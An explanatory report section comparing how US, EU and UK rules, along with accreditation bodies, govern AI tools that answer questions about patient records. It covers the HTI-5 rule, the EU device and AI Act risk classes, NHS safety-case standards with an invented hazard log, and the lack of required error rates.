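The government published the final HTI-5 rule, which is narrower than the proposal, on 28 October 2026. It takes effect on 28 December, except for some parts that take effect on 1 January 2027 (GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*). Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule removes 14 criteria, revises seven and keeps 39. It keeps the privacy and security criteria, so certified systems must still be able to produce audit reports, but it drops the model card and risk-management requirements.

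*HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that welcomes the rule, explains why ONC kept the security criteria. Healthcare providers feared that developers would drop the features and leave hospitals to check for them. Small and rural providers were the most worried, because they have the least power to negotiate for them in contracts. The same argument applies to model cards, but ONC decided differently there because it found that clinicians rarely opened the cards and that the benefits didn't justify the cost.

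ONC may well be right about clinicians, but, as some public comments pointed out, the people who needed the cards were those who choose and monitor a hospital's software. ONC also argued that the safety of algorithms is the FDA's responsibility, yet many decision-support tools in record systems fall outside the FDA's device rules. According to Nonalgorithmic, the federal minimum for those tools is now only the rule against discrimination, which would not cover a query that is equally wrong for everyone.

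Hospitals can still require the 31 facts in their purchase contracts and ask for them again with each model update. They can also save the current cards before 28 December. Nonalgorithmic recommends recording how often staff overrule a tool, and cites a Medicare pilot in which AI reviewed requests for treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests and the approval rate rose to 84% after human review, so reviewers reversed more than half of the cases the AI did not approve. These figures became public only because someone kept records and a lawsuit released them.

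HTI-5 also loosens some testing requirements. According to Gayed, developers no longer have to file annual real-world testing plans, and they can attest that they followed safety-focused design instead of running formal usability tests. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), the text of the final rule, says that future certification should favour FHIR interfaces that "move beyond read-only interactions". An agent using such an interface could change the record as well as misread it.

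### The European Union

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease in individual patients. Official EU guidance excludes software that only stores or transmits data or performs a "simple search". A fixed screen that shows the last potassium value is clearly excluded, but it is less certain whether an LLM that interprets a free-form question still performs a simple search.

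Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class of software that counts as a medical device. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that recommends doses could easily be in class IIb or III. From class IIa upwards, an independent body normally has to assess the product before sale. Hospitals that build a device for their own use can avoid that assessment under certain conditions, including that no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs.

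The class also largely determines how the AI Act applies. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device rules require an independent assessment. A dose recommender in class IIa or above would therefore be high-risk, while a lookup tool that isn't a device would not be by this route. The Act also lists high-risk uses, including the triage of emergency patients. General question answering is not on that list, but a system sold to rank patients in an emergency department would be covered.

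After the postponement, these duties start in December 2027 for the listed uses and in August 2028 for medical devices. The classes may also change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed revising the device rules, including how they classify software.

### The United Kingdom's safety case

England requires a written safety argument for health software whether or not the software is a medical device. Standard DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the product. Each must appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. Each must also keep a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how badly it could harm a patient and what reduces the risk. Each must then use this evidence to argue in a safety case report that the system is safe enough for its intended use.

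The two standards divide the work sensibly for a record-query system, because a manufacturer can test whether its model handles units correctly, but only the hospital knows that its laboratory reports creatinine in two different units.

The table sketches three log entries for an invented system. The ratings use guessed likelihoods and follow an example matrix in the NHS guidance, which combines harm and likelihood into a score from 1 to 5. A risk of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and a 3 is acceptable only if reducing it further is impractical.

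| | Missed allergy | Old result shown as current | Another patient's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The system reports no penicillin allergy, but the record holds one | The system gives January's creatinine as the current value | The system returns a potassium value from a patient with the same name |
| Cause | The query searches for "penicillin" and the entry says "amoxicillin" | The query has no filter for the current stay | The model fills in the patient's name instead of the number |
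| Worst likely harm | Major: fatal allergic reaction | Considerable: wrong drug dose, severe injury with recovery | Major: unnecessary urgent treatment |
| Risk before controls | 3 (medium likelihood) | 3 (medium likelihood) | 3 (low likelihood) |
| Controls | Always show the whole allergy table; never turn an empty result into "no allergy" | Reject queries without a stay or start date; show the date with the value | Software supplies the number of the open chart; the answer shows name and date of birth |
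| Evidence | Tests on 60 patients with unusual allergy entries | Tests on patients with several stays | Attempts to request a second patient's data |
| Risk after controls | 2 (very low likelihood) | 2 (low likelihood) | 2 (very low likelihood) |

The hazard log's weak point is that it rates likelihood in words. A fault that affects 1 question in 2,000 may sound like "very low", but a hospital whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day would see it about every other day. A good entry would give the expected number of cases a year and the test result that estimate is based on. Even so, the log requires somebody to name the hazard and sign for the control, and no US rule requires this for an unregulated lookup tool.

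The device rules also apply. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, products that use generative AI to summarize are likely to be medical devices. The FDA is less strict about summaries, so a company selling the same chart summarizer in the US and the UK may have to register it only in the UK.

### Accreditation and professional bodies

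In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It asks hospitals to set up formal oversight of AI, tell patients about its use where appropriate, and find out before buying a tool how the developer tested it and on which patients. After installation, hospitals should monitor the tool in proportion to its risk and report safety events confidentially. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital can't lose its accreditation for ignoring it.

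ECRI, an American patient-safety organisation, put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. It advises hospitals to train clinicians, set up AI committees and regularly audit how well the tools perform. This advice is sensible, but it leaves the difficult decisions, such as how many answers to audit, to each hospital's committee.

### Error rates and tests on local data

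None of these rules sets a maximum error rate for answers about a patient's record. They differ in who has to choose one and in whether anybody must test the system where it will run:

| Rule | Error rate | Test on the hospital's own data |
|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance, for software outside the device rules | None | None, but the developer should describe its validation data so that clinicians can compare their own patients |
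| HTI-1 model cards, until 28 December 2026 | None, but developers disclose performance | The card has a field for results on local data, which developers may mark as unavailable |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk devices from August 2028 | The developer sets thresholds in advance and declares the accuracy | The hospital must monitor the system in use, but need not test it first |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The manufacturer and the hospital each decide what risk is acceptable | The hospital must assess its own installation and chooses the evidence |
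| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | None | Recommended as part of checking and monitoring, but voluntary |

There are reasons not to set a single error limit in law, because no one rate suits every kind of question and there is no agreed way to count errors, even for benchmarks. The EU avoids these problems by requiring the developer to commit to a threshold before testing. But the developer chooses that threshold, and its test data may be very different from the hospital's records.

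DCB0160 comes closest to requiring a local test, since a hospital can hardly argue that its installation is safe without evidence from that installation. A US hospital could install a read-only lookup tool that answers 5% of questions wrongly and break none of the rules in the table, although it could still face a malpractice claim after an injury.
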